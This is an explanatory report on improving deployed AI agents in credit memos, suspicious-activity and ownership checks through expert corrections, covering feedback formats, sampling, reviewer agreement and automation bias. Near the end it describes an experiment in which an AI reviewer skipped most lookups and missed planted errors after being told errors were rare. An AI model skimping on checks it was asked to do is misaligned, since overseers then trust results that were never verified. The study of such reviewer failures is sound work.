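# Coaching deployed AI agents with expert feedback in credit, compliance and similar work: methods and limits

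## What it means to coach a deployed agent in credit and compliance work

Coaching a deployed AI agent means trying to improve its behavior using experts' feedback on its work. Banks, payment companies and other regulated firms now use agents for work that trained staff used to do alone. The corporate-card company Ramp has an agent that reviews expenses, and Stripe, a payments company, uses agents in compliance reviews. A credit analyst, underwriter or compliance officer usually reads what the agent produces before anyone acts on it. These reviewers find mistakes, and many of them can give corrections, which state what the right output or action would have been and can be used to coach the agent.

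### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that uses tools, instructions and access to records to carry out a task in several steps. The language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Billions of numbers inside it, called weights, determine what it produces, and training on a very large body of text sets them. The rest of the agent is more ordinary software, which Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The harness assembles the model's input text, runs the tools the model calls, tracks the task and schedules checks. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the agent receives a goal, splits it into smaller tasks, calls a tool such as a database search, looks at the result and revises its plan.

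The model's weights stay the same from one case to the next, so an analyst's correction has no effect on later cases unless someone saves it where the agent will find it. A firm can, however, freely edit the material around the model. Instructions set out the agent's role and procedure, and policy text gives it rules such as the bank's lending limits. A memory store holds written lessons from earlier cases, which the agent searches as it works. Tools handle tasks that a language model does unreliably or cannot do, such as calculating a ratio or writing to the loan system.

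All of this text tends to grow. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed many more. About half of the deployed systems had standing instructions of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 12% had more than 10,000. The long ones seem, from the interviews, to have grown as teams added exceptions and policy constraints. The teams had also learned that instructions suited to one model can fail with its successor, so some keep the old model running after its developer releases a new one.

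### Three tasks

A credit officer or committee uses a credit memo to decide whether to lend to a business. To prepare it, an analyst collects the borrower's tax returns and financial statements and copies the figures into a standard layout, which bankers call spreading. The analyst then calculates ratios such as the debt service coverage ratio, which divides the cash a business has available for loan payments by the payments due. Cash of $600,000 against payments of $500,000 gives 1.2, a modest cushion. But if $150,000 of that cash came from the sale of a warehouse, regular earnings give only 0.9, which is not enough to cover the payments. The analyst then describes the company, its market and the collateral, compares the request with the bank's credit policy, and recommends terms.

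Marcus Chromik of Deutsche Bank, interviewed in McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, said that financial analysis and the assessment of business model risk were among the first uses the bank thought of. This kind of drafting uses a core set of data, recurs often and takes a good share of the effort in the credit process. One agent already on the market covers the financial part of the credit memo. Its engineer, Phillip Byram, describes it in nCino's *From Prototype to Production*. The analyst uploads a tax return and types a one-line instruction. The agent extracts the figures, writes them into the bank's spreading system and stops. It locks the figures and writes a summary with the main ratios only after the analyst has checked and confirmed them. Byram says that the process takes about a minute, against thirty minutes or more with earlier tools, and that the agent went into production at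 a first institution in March 2026. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, given without an error rate. Byram has also demonstrated a version that runs in the background and asks for confirmation at the end, so the analyst sees the figures only after the analysis built on them is complete.

A compliance investigation starts when monitoring software or an employee notices something unusual, such as a restaurant depositing $9,500 in cash four times in two weeks, each time just under the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash transactions. The investigator pulls the account history and the customer's file and looks for an innocent explanation. If none turns up, the bank may have to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual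 that US bank examiners use, sets out when a report is required. The broadest trigger covers transactions of $5,000 or more where the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money may involve crime, that the customer designed the transactions to evade the reporting rules, or that they have no apparent lawful purpose and the facts offer no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file. If it has not identified a suspect, FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Suspicious Activity Report (BSA-SAR)* allows up to 60 days in total.

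An agent can gather the records, propose to close or escalate the alert, and draft the report's narrative. The narrative is important because it is the only free-text account of what happened, but FFIEC says some banks file narratives too incomplete or disorganised to analyse. Banks can leave even less explanation when they decide not to file. Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance* explains that FinCEN has encouraged banks to document these decisions but does not require it, and that a short statement is usually enough. A firm that wants to coach an agent from its old cases may therefore have pages of reasoning on the alerts it reported but only a line or two on those it closed.

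When a company opens an account, the bank has to establish who the customer is and which people own it. The bank starts with registration papers and identity documents, then traces ownership through any intermediate companies until it reaches natural persons. Suppose the bank's policy is to record anyone with a stake of 25% or more. A woman who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of the customer has an indirect stake of 30%, so she should be recorded. An agent that stops at the first layer will record the holding company and miss her.

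The rules for this task changed recently. A 2016 US rule, in effect since 2018, made banks and credit unions identify and verify a business customer's owners each time it opened a new account, according to *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements* from America's Credit Unions. FinCEN relaxed the rule on 13 February 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says institutions may now limit the check to when a customer opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. An agent that still works from the older text will ask long-standing customers for papers the bank no longer needs. Someone has to edit the policy text to fix that, but the model can stay the same.

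### Repairing the output and changing the agent

A review corrects bad outputs and can also change the agent, but firms often describe these as one job. An analyst corrects an output by taking the warehouse sale out of the cash figure, so that the committee reads 0.9 instead of 1.2. The review also changes the agent if the agent then leaves one-off sales out of the next borrower's figures. The rest of this report concerns changes to the agent, which do not follow automatically from correcting its outputs. If a reviewer corrects six wrong memos in every hundred but the agent does not change, the reviewer will find about six in the next hundred as well.

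The pause in nCino's product is meant to stop errors. Byram presents it as a control on what the agent writes into a production banking system, and doesn't describe any way for an analyst's edit to change the agent itself. The investment firm Bridgewater has built a way to do this for its research tool. When the tool returns bad data, an investor can press a "teach" button, which sets the system to examine what went wrong and turn it into an improvement, according to *Agentic slowdown* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026). Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, said a payments agent there has a human manager responsible for both training it and quality control, according to Reuters' *Wall Street banks ramp up digital assistants in bid to win productivity race* (2026). These accounts of Bridgewater and BNY don't show how often teaching an agent prevents it from repeating an error.

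A correction can change either the text and tools around the agent's model or the model's weights. Changing the weights requires further training.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. Most commonly, the firm collects examples of the task with the answers its experts want, and a training program adjusts the weights in small steps until the model becomes more likely to produce those answers. The model then applies what it learned to every case without having to look anything up.

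Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores, so nobody has to write out the right answer. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

The reward is the score that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase. A bank might set it to 1 when a reviewer approves a memo and 0 when the reviewer rejects it. Training uses only this score, so a wrong memo gets the same reward as a correct one if the reviewer approves both.

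Most firms don't change the weights of the models they use. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models as the developer supplied them, five used fine-tuning at least sometimes, and one, in scientific research, used a model trained with reinforcement learning. The teams said that training takes a lot of effort and has to be repeated whenever the underlying model changes. A firm that rents a model can also retrain it only on the supplier's terms, and in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on models from outside suppliers.

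### How a reviewer can tell that an output is wrong

Feedback is no more reliable than the reviewer's way of knowing the right answer, which differs from one line of an output to the next.

| What settles the question | Example from a credit memo | Example from compliance work | When the reviewer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document | Does the revenue figure match the tax return? | Does the owner's date of birth match the passport? | Within minutes |
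| A written rule | Is the loan within the policy limit for this industry? | Does the case meet the $5,000 threshold? | Within minutes, if the rule is clear and current |
| A later outcome | Does the borrower repay? | Does the customer turn out to be laundering money? | Years later, or never |
| Judgement alone | Can the managers carry out their plan? | Is the customer's explanation reasonable? | No record settles it |

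One paragraph of a credit memo can contain all four. A reviewer who approves it may have checked the figures against the tax return and the loan against the policy, and given an opinion on the rest. The approval looks the same in the log whether or not the reviewer made those checks.

Mousavizadeh and Ayles quote Faraz Shafiq, who heads AI products at Wells Fargo, as saying that if a borrower defaults, the bank may find out five years after the decision. The bank, whose mortgage process has roughly 1,100 steps, therefore breaks long processes into small tasks whose results are easy to verify. This moves much of the work into the rows of the table where an answer exists the same day, which helps coaching. The lending decision itself still can't be checked that soon, because a loan can go bad even when every figure matches its document. Programming avoids this delay because a test suite shows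 within minutes whether code runs. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues examined had no such signal, and one team learned of its insurance agent's errors only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

### How far firms have deployed such agents

The published figures for 2026 differ, mostly because they count different things. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were at least piloting agents (57% of financial technology companies and 45% of traditional institutions) and 23% had gone beyond a pilot. Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. KPMG (2026) surveyed US banks in April and May and found that 39% had deployed agents, and Reuters cites a June survey by the same firm in which 51% of banks were piloting them.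 In a vendor-commissioned poll summarised in EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI*, 18% of respondents were actively deploying agents and 33% were testing them.

The widest gap between adoption figures comes from a single consultancy, Capgemini. Banking Dive reports that three in five banks told Capgemini they use agents for loan processing and customer onboarding. But in American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, a Capgemini executive says that fewer than about 10% have put critical workloads into production. Both can be true if "use" includes a trial in one department. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating adoption claims cautiously because the industry has no clear definition of an agent.

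Counting launched products avoids some of this. By August 2026, more than half of the 50 banks that Mousavizadeh and Ayles track had at least one agentic tool in production. The agentic share of newly launched tools had fallen from 30% to 17% in one quarter, largely because banks were now attempting whole processes, which take longer to build. Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain told Reuters that banks still use agents mainly for internal purposes and keep a person involved in any critical function. Most large banks probably have an agent somewhere, with few letting one decide anything important alone. Bankers are particularly wary of using agents in lending. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, 33% of respondents named lending and underwriting as the area where agents without enough human checks pose the greatest risk.

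The best-known estimate, from Pan and colleagues, is that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but it is uncertain. They received 306 survey responses and kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, so the 74% represents 23 systems. Even a random sample of that size would leave a range of roughly 57% to 86%. Respondents could also select several methods. About half used a second language model to judge outputs and 42% used fixed rules, often alongside human review. The 74% therefore counts the systems that people check, whether or not people are the main check. Finance and banking was among the leading fields in the survey, but the 74% covers all fields. The data end in November 2025, when the teams were using models several generations older than today's.

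The interviews are better evidence of how the checking works. Every team that used a model as judge also used human reviewers, and two of them described sending experts the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with agreed answers). They judged their agents by comparing versions in live use, by monitoring, and by feedback from users and experts. As a result, many relied on the same people to correct the agent and to say whether it had improved.

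## Collecting corrections from experts

The form of an expert's feedback limits what a firm can do with it later. In the credit memo example, the agent counted a $150,000 warehouse sale as ordinary cash and so reported a debt service coverage ratio of 1.2 instead of 0.9. The analyst can respond in at least seven ways, ranging from doing nothing to scoring the whole memo against a list of criteria. Responses closer to full scoring mostly take more of the analyst's time and give the agent more to learn from.

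### Seven responses to one wrong figure

Silent acceptance means the analyst forwards the memo to the credit committee unchanged. This takes no extra work, and firms collect a great deal of it, but the analyst may have checked the ratio and missed the sale, or never read the page. Sometimes nobody has looked at all. Ramp's agent approves three in four in-policy expenses without a person seeing them, according to the company's *It’s time to rewrite your expense policy for AI*. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at the chip company NVIDIA gave an internal assistant 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. The assistant handled about 2,000 queries a week, so the complaints cover roughly 2% of its answers, but the rest were not necessarily correct.

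An analyst who has read the memo can approve or reject it in seconds. If the analyst rejects it, the bank knows that somebody objected, but not whether the problem was the ratio, the collateral or the recommendation. An agent trained on that rejection might become more cautious in general but still count asset sales as income. NVIDIA's engineers had to analyse the complaints, partly by hand, to find out what had gone wrong, and the two faults they then fixed explained only about 8% of the complaints. An approval is as ambiguous as no response, because an analyst can press "approve" without reading the memo.

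With an edit, the analyst changes the ratio in the memo from 1.2 to 0.9. The analyst has to make this change anyway before the memo goes to committee, so collecting it takes almost no extra work, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) recommends edits as feedback for that reason. The edit gives the agent the right answer for this memo but no explanation, so the agent could learn to leave out one-off sales or just to write lower ratios.

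Edits mislead most when the expert knows something that the agent could not have known. If the tax return shows only a total and the analyst heard about the warehouse over the phone, an agent trained to reproduce the analyst's edit learns to cut cash figures without evidence. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found this problem in medicine. They studied 30,000 patient visits with notes drafted by an AI product and edited by clinicians, and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained something the model's inputs did not support. Because those notes were private, the researchers simulated edits to hospital summaries and trained three small models on them. The summaries became more like what clinicians write, but all three models made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers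 undid the unsupported edits before training, the summaries still improved, with little or no loss of accuracy. A bank could apply the same filter by checking whether the file the agent had would justify each edit.

With reason codes, the analyst makes the edit and then picks a reason from a menu, such as "one-off income counted as recurring". This takes a few more seconds and lets the bank count each kind of error across many analysts. But the analyst can report only the reasons on the menu. If none fits, people will choose the nearest one or "other", and a hurried analyst may choose whatever is at the top.

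In a written correction, the analyst might say, "Leave out the warehouse sale. Coverage should use cash that the business earns every year." Writing this takes a minute or so, and the agent can apply it to a different borrower with a different asset. The agent can also apply it too widely. A car-rental company sells part of its fleet every year, so an agent that leaves out every asset sale will understate the company's cash. Experts also sometimes misdiagnose the error, as in some of the comments that Shukla and colleagues received.

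Written comments are also an unreliable way to fix the memo being reviewed. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, asked 15 people who had written research papers to improve AI summaries of papers they knew. Some found that when they gave written comments, the model repeated its mistakes or undid earlier fixes. Participants found editing the text directly less tiring, and rated a mixture of edits and comments highest. For routine credit work, an edit with one sentence of explanation is probably the best use of an analyst's time.

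For a comparison, the agent drafts the paragraph twice and the analyst picks the better version. This suits questions of tone and emphasis, where the analyst may find it easier to recognise a good paragraph than to write one. It can fail to correct the ratio, because both drafts may contain the wrong figure, 1.2. If the analyst picks the clearer draft, the agent learns to imitate a paragraph that contains the error.

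To score the memo on a rubric, the analyst might give up to 40 points for figures, 30 for compliance with policy and 30 for the narrative. Someone has to write the rubric first, and scoring takes longer than the other methods here, but the bank learns which part of the memo was weak and can later turn the scores into a reward for training. The weighted total can hide a serious error, though. A memo might score 95 despite a wrong ratio that would change the lending decision. The bank can prevent this by failing any memo with a material error, meaning one that would change the decision or break a rule. Averages also lose detail. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators gave AI-drafted suspicious activity reports an average of 70% for completeness, which doesn't identify the missing facts.

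### Airbnb's pilot

Airbnb collected several of these forms at once in customer support. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe the pilot, which the company ran on its own system. The "agents" in the title are human support staff. For each customer message, the system searched a collection of about ten thousand documents and drafted two replies. The support worker then gave four kinds of feedback:

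- which reply was better, and by how much
- whether they would use it, and why
- which of the documents the system had found were relevant
- which policy or other knowledge it had missed

Forty staff did this for more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each. The median time for each step was between one and two minutes, but the mean times add up to nearly 16 minutes a case, perhaps because some people left the form open while they did other work. Reviewers and a language model compared the feedback with what the staff did next, and caught people who said they preferred one reply but sent the other.

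The question about missing knowledge addresses the main weakness of edits. An analyst who heard about the warehouse over the phone can report that the sale agreement was not in the file, and the bank can then add the agreement instead of training the agent to guess. Airbnb found that it helps to ask this question during the case. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the answers staff gave then, but with only 63.9% of those staff gave afterwards. The delay made almost no difference to the other three kinds of feedback.

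Airbnb then retrained the system on the feedback and compared the retrained system with the original and with a version trained on labels people produced offline in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

| Measure | Original | Offline labels | Live feedback | Gain over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of relevant documents among the first 75 found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 11.7% |
| Precision: share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 14.8% |
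| Helpfulness of the reply | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 8.4% |

The gains in the last column are relative. In absolute terms, recall rose by 7.4 percentage points. Offline labels alone produced about half of that gain and more than half of the other two gains. Live collection made a bigger difference to speed, cutting the time to update the models from three months to weeks.

The pilot also showed that comparisons can mislead. In a separate test, training on the replies that staff preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on the preferred replies that staff had also chosen to use gave a helpfulness of 0.718 and a citation accuracy of 0.137. A bank that collects comparisons should therefore check the figures and sources in the preferred draft separately.

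### What experts add to a model's own checking

A firm could save the experts' time by asking the model to check its own work. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much feedback adds to this self-checking. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mainly in programming, mathematics and logic. Another model created 2,000 flawed answers by planting errors in them, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail, and wrote feedback on each error at three levels of detail. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve the answers with and without the feedback. The table shows the share of errors they fixed. The researchers tested the two less detailed levels on fewer questions.

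| Feedback given to the model | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Self-checking is worth doing first, since the larger model fixed most of the errors without help. Given a full correction, it fixed about two thirds of the errors it had missed, compared with about a quarter when it was told only that something was wrong. That is a good reason to ask experts for more than a judgment of right or wrong.

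The planted errors made the test easier than real work in some ways. The feedback came from a model that knew the answer, so it was more dependable than a tired analyst's. Every answer also contained an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often self-checking makes a correct answer wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The larger model resolved 70% of the problems without the feedback and 89% with it, and the smaller model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it. These results are weaker evidence, because a language model judged whether each new answer addressed the user's complaint. That test favours a model that has seen the complaint, and the judge agreed only weakly with human annotators.

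The study also gives a reason not to rely on a model alone to judge whether feedback has helped. In cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the researchers asked a strong model which answer was better. When the answers came from the larger model, the judging model chose the fixed one 54.6% of the time for planted errors and 34% of the time for real conversations. It seemed to favour changes of style. Models were also worse at judging problems they had failed to fix unaided, so a second opinion from a similar model may miss the same errors.

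In credit work, an expert can also know facts that are missing from the agent's records, such as the warehouse sale. The agent cannot find these facts by checking its own work. They also make raw edits risky to train on, so the bank has to add the missing fact to the file as well as correct the memo.

### Which cases the experts see

Experts cannot read everything, so many firms send them only the cases that the agent escalates. Ramp's agent sorts expenses into approve, reject and needs review. Its engineers avoid asking the model for a numerical confidence score because it almost always returns 70–80%, according to Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*.

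It makes sense to give the doubtful cases to a person, but they are a biased sample of the agent's work. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 memos and escalates 200, and that 40 of the escalated memos and 24 of the other 800 contain a material error. A bank that reviews only the escalated memos will see an error rate of 20%, when the true rate is 6.4%, and will miss the other 24 errors, which are probably of a different kind. An agent may escalate a memo because a tax return is illegible, but it has no reason to escalate the one on the warehouse sale, because the cash figure matches the return exactly. Coaching on escalated memos alone would not correct confident mistakes like that one.

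The bank can find some of these errors by also reviewing a random sample of the 800 memos that were not escalated. If it reads 100 of them, it should find about three errors. Each sampled memo represents eight, so three errors imply 24 among the 800. Adding the 40 from the escalated memos gives 64 in 1,000, which is the true rate. This is called inverse-propensity weighting, and Zhao and colleagues propose it as a future step for Airbnb. The bank can also sample large loans more heavily if it records each memo's chance of being chosen.

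Three errors in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8%, so the bank should combine several months of samples before it draws conclusions. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error, but they miss some. Even so, the random sample is the only part of the review that can reveal errors the agent makes with high confidence.

### Who reviews, and what to do when experts disagree

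The person who uses the agent's output is the cheapest reviewer, but may let mistakes through. Ramp's engineers found that finance teams were "nicer than you might expect" and often approved reasonable expenses that broke the policy. An agent that learned from those approvals could have become too lenient. Ramp gave more reasons in a later talk, summarised in ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026). Some users didn't know the policy, some trusted their employees without checking, and some made careless decisions, particularly at weekends. Neither account gives figures for how often this happened.

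Ramp therefore built separate sets of expenses with agreed answers. Its staff from product, engineering, design and other teams met every week to decide the right answers, using only information in the system. Each person had 100 examples to label beforehand, though some did not finish. Such a mixed group can do this work when a written policy settles most questions, but it would be much less useful for judging whether a borrower's managers can carry out their plan.

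It also helps if reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer, so that their decisions are independent of it. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* describes a test in which every expense goes to a human reviewer but only administrators can see the agent's recommendations.

Experts will sometimes disagree, and the plain rate of agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two analysts each approve 90 of the same 100 memos and give the same verdict on 84. If they had approved memos at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

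kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) here, or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

Experts in money laundering can disagree widely about the same outputs. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a junior practitioner, a senior practitioner and a language-technology researcher scored the same 28 model outputs on one rubric. On a step called "Match", the junior passed 27 outputs, the senior 19 and the researcher 15, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.10. A firm that asked only the junior would have collected one objection on that step, while the senior would have given it nine. The outputs were a deliberate mix of right and wrong answers, so the pass rates are not typical of everyday work. Kappa can also mislead when nearly every output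 passes. On a step called "Parse", all three people agreed on 27 of the 28 outputs, yet kappa was slightly below zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. Firms should therefore look at the raw agreement rate as well as kappa.

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between experts is a majority vote. Jeong and colleagues drew random samples of 25 from their simulated edits, showed each one to three nurse practitioners and took the majority view. All three agreed on whether an edit was reasonable for 88% of the edits, but on whether it would improve notes in general or reflected one clinician's preference for only 64%.

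When experts disagree about a correction, a vote is a poor way to settle it if a better method is available, because two juniors can outvote a senior who is right. If a document holds the answer, someone should check it. If the experts read a rule differently, the person responsible for the rule should decide what it means and rewrite it. If the question is purely one of judgement, a senior expert can decide, or the firm can record both opinions and not coach the agent on that point.

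### Whether the agent or the policy was wrong

A reviewer may overrule an agent because the agent misread a rule, the rule is bad, or the case deserves an exception. If the firm treats every overruling as the agent's mistake, it will coach the agent to ignore rules that the firm still expects its staff to follow.

When a reviewer approves an expense that Ramp's agent marked as out of policy, or rejects one that it marked as in policy, the software asks why, and one of the choices is "Policy is wrong". According to Ramp's *Update your policy on the fly during expense review*, the software then shows the reviewer a suggested change to the policy text. An administrator can apply the change immediately, but an ordinary reviewer can only propose it. The approval or rejection goes ahead in either case. If an administrator applies the change, the agent also reassesses up to 200 pending expenses.

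Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* says that complaints about a wrong assessment go to Ramp, which uses them to improve the system, while exceptions appear on the expense's own record. According to Ramp's *Policy Suggestions & the Policy Agent*, the company also looks for rules that conflict, lack detail or leave out common kinds of spending. It uses reviewers' feedback and cases where the agent was unsure, without waiting for a reviewer to name a faulty rule.

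Reviewers will not always know whether the mistake lies in the policy or in the agent's work. One test is to give the policy and the file to a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's answer. If the bank's policy defines available cash as everything received during the year, the colleague will also arrive at 1.2 for the warehouse borrower, and the bank needs to change the definition. If the policy says to count only recurring cash, the agent made the mistake.

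Limiting who can apply a change is particularly important in a bank. A lenient reviewer can easily blame the policy, and a credit policy that changed whenever a reviewer objected would soon stop restraining anyone. The bank also has no authority to change some rules, such as the $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity reports.

Ramp says that companies with vague policies have about twice as many expenses sent to a person. Among customers that had used the agent for at least six months, the share of cases in which it was unsure fell by roughly 60% between the first month and the sixth. These figures come from marketing material, and an agent can be unsure less often without becoming more accurate. Ramp's dashboard shows how often reviewers agree with the agent. That rate rises when the agent improves, but also when a company rewrites its policy to allow what its reviewers were already approving.

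## How many errors reviewers catch, and what helps them catch more

A bank can only coach an agent on the errors its reviewers notice. If an analyst misses the warehouse sale, the log shows an approved memo with a coverage ratio of 1.2, and anyone who later uses the log to improve the agent will treat 1.2 as correct. Reviewers also introduce errors by changing things that were right.

### Detection rates and false corrections

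The detection rate is the share of material errors that reviewers catch. A false correction happens when a reviewer changes or rejects an output that was already right. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 memos and 60 contain a material error. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors find 42 and miss 18, which coaching will not remove because nobody reported them. If the reviewers also change or reject 2% of the 940 sound memos, they make about 19 false corrections. Nearly a third of the 61 corrections are then wrong.

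The share of corrections that are wrong grows as the agent improves. If only 10 of 1,000 memos had errors, the same reviewers would catch seven and make about 20 false corrections, so about three quarters of their corrections would be wrong. A bank with a good agent therefore has more reason to check corrections before using them to coach the agent than a bank with a weaker one.

Studies need to measure both the share of errors reviewers catch and the share of sound memos they reject, because reviewers can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious. A reviewer who rejects every memo catches every error. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell good work from bad, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the person needs before rejecting the work. Telling reviewers to be more careful may change only their criterion, so that they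 catch more errors but also reject more sound memos. Giving them better evidence can improve their sensitivity.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about this because people who check a model that is usually right get bored and stop seeing its mistakes. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give that evidence more weight.

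Even patient reviewers can have this problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

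Participants who worked this way got 74% right, about what they would have got by accepting every answer without any research. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including when they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that participants found support for some of the model's claims and took it as support for the conclusion. A credit analyst can make the same mistake after confirming that revenue, interest and total cash match the tax return, because those matches don't show whether the warehouse sale belongs in the ratio.

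In the researchers' other study, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with an older model. The model's answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases (38%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Across all the questions, consulting the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

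Reviewers find an error much more easily when it contradicts something on the screen. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and asked them to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Two decisions were right and three were wrong. Everyone saw the same applicants, but each person got one of four kinds of explanation. The table gives the share of people who judged each decision correctly.

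| Decision | All the available data | Factors the algorithm used | Factors used, with averages and sources | The same, plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong: used a debt record the applicant didn't have | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Wrong: relied on a single factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong: ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

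The false debt record was easy to catch because it disagreed with the applicant's profile. To catch the last error, people had to notice that the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000, and no information on the screen conflicted. Showing them the exact rule made this harder. The researchers suggest that people given a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. The extra text may also have hidden the problem. People who saw more of the algorithm's workings were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76–78%, against 72%), although they were worse at it.

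The participants were consumers, and a credit analyst would probably notice a missing income of that size. Three of the five decisions were also wrong, a far higher share than in a bank's review queue. But the warehouse sale is the same kind of error as the ignored income. An analyst who reads a memo that sets out $600,000 divided by $500,000 may check the division, which is correct, and miss the error.

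### Rare errors and hurried reviewers

As errors become rarer, a reviewer has less reason to look for them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found it is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

A caught error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed one costs c minutes to sort out later. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. At that point, the share of outputs that still contain an error is

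κ / (c − R)

The agent's error rate does not appear in this formula. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to sort out later, the reviewer should stop when 5/590, or 0.85%, of outputs still contain one. As the agent improves, the reviewer therefore spends less time checking but leaves just as many errors, and so catches a smaller share of the agent's errors. This holds until the agent makes so few errors that checking isn't worthwhile at all.

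| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Outputs with a missed error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9.8 minutes | 0.85% | 86% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 58% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 0% |

So the detection rate can fall even if reviewers haven't become lazy. But the calculation leaves out the value of corrections for coaching the agent, which is a reason for a bank to ask for more checking than the formula gives.

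Reviewers can also misjudge how rare errors are. Lijo tested the effect of this using only AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs drafted by a smaller model, each with nine figures on three companies. It could look up any figure in the companies' filings, and was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and missed nine of the 12 errors.

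The reviewer's arithmetic was reasonable given the 3% error rate it had been told. Skipping the check would lose an expected 18 minutes (3% of 600), while nine lookups would take 27. Adding a warning that the 3% was unverified hardly helped, and the reviewer still missed seven errors. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. It fixed every error that its lookups exposed.

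People may not follow such costs as closely as a model does. But an analyst who has approved seemingly clean memos for months will also form an opinion about how often the agent is wrong, and the errors the analyst missed will make that opinion too favourable. The bank can use the random sample described in the previous section to give its reviewers a better estimate of the agent's error rate.

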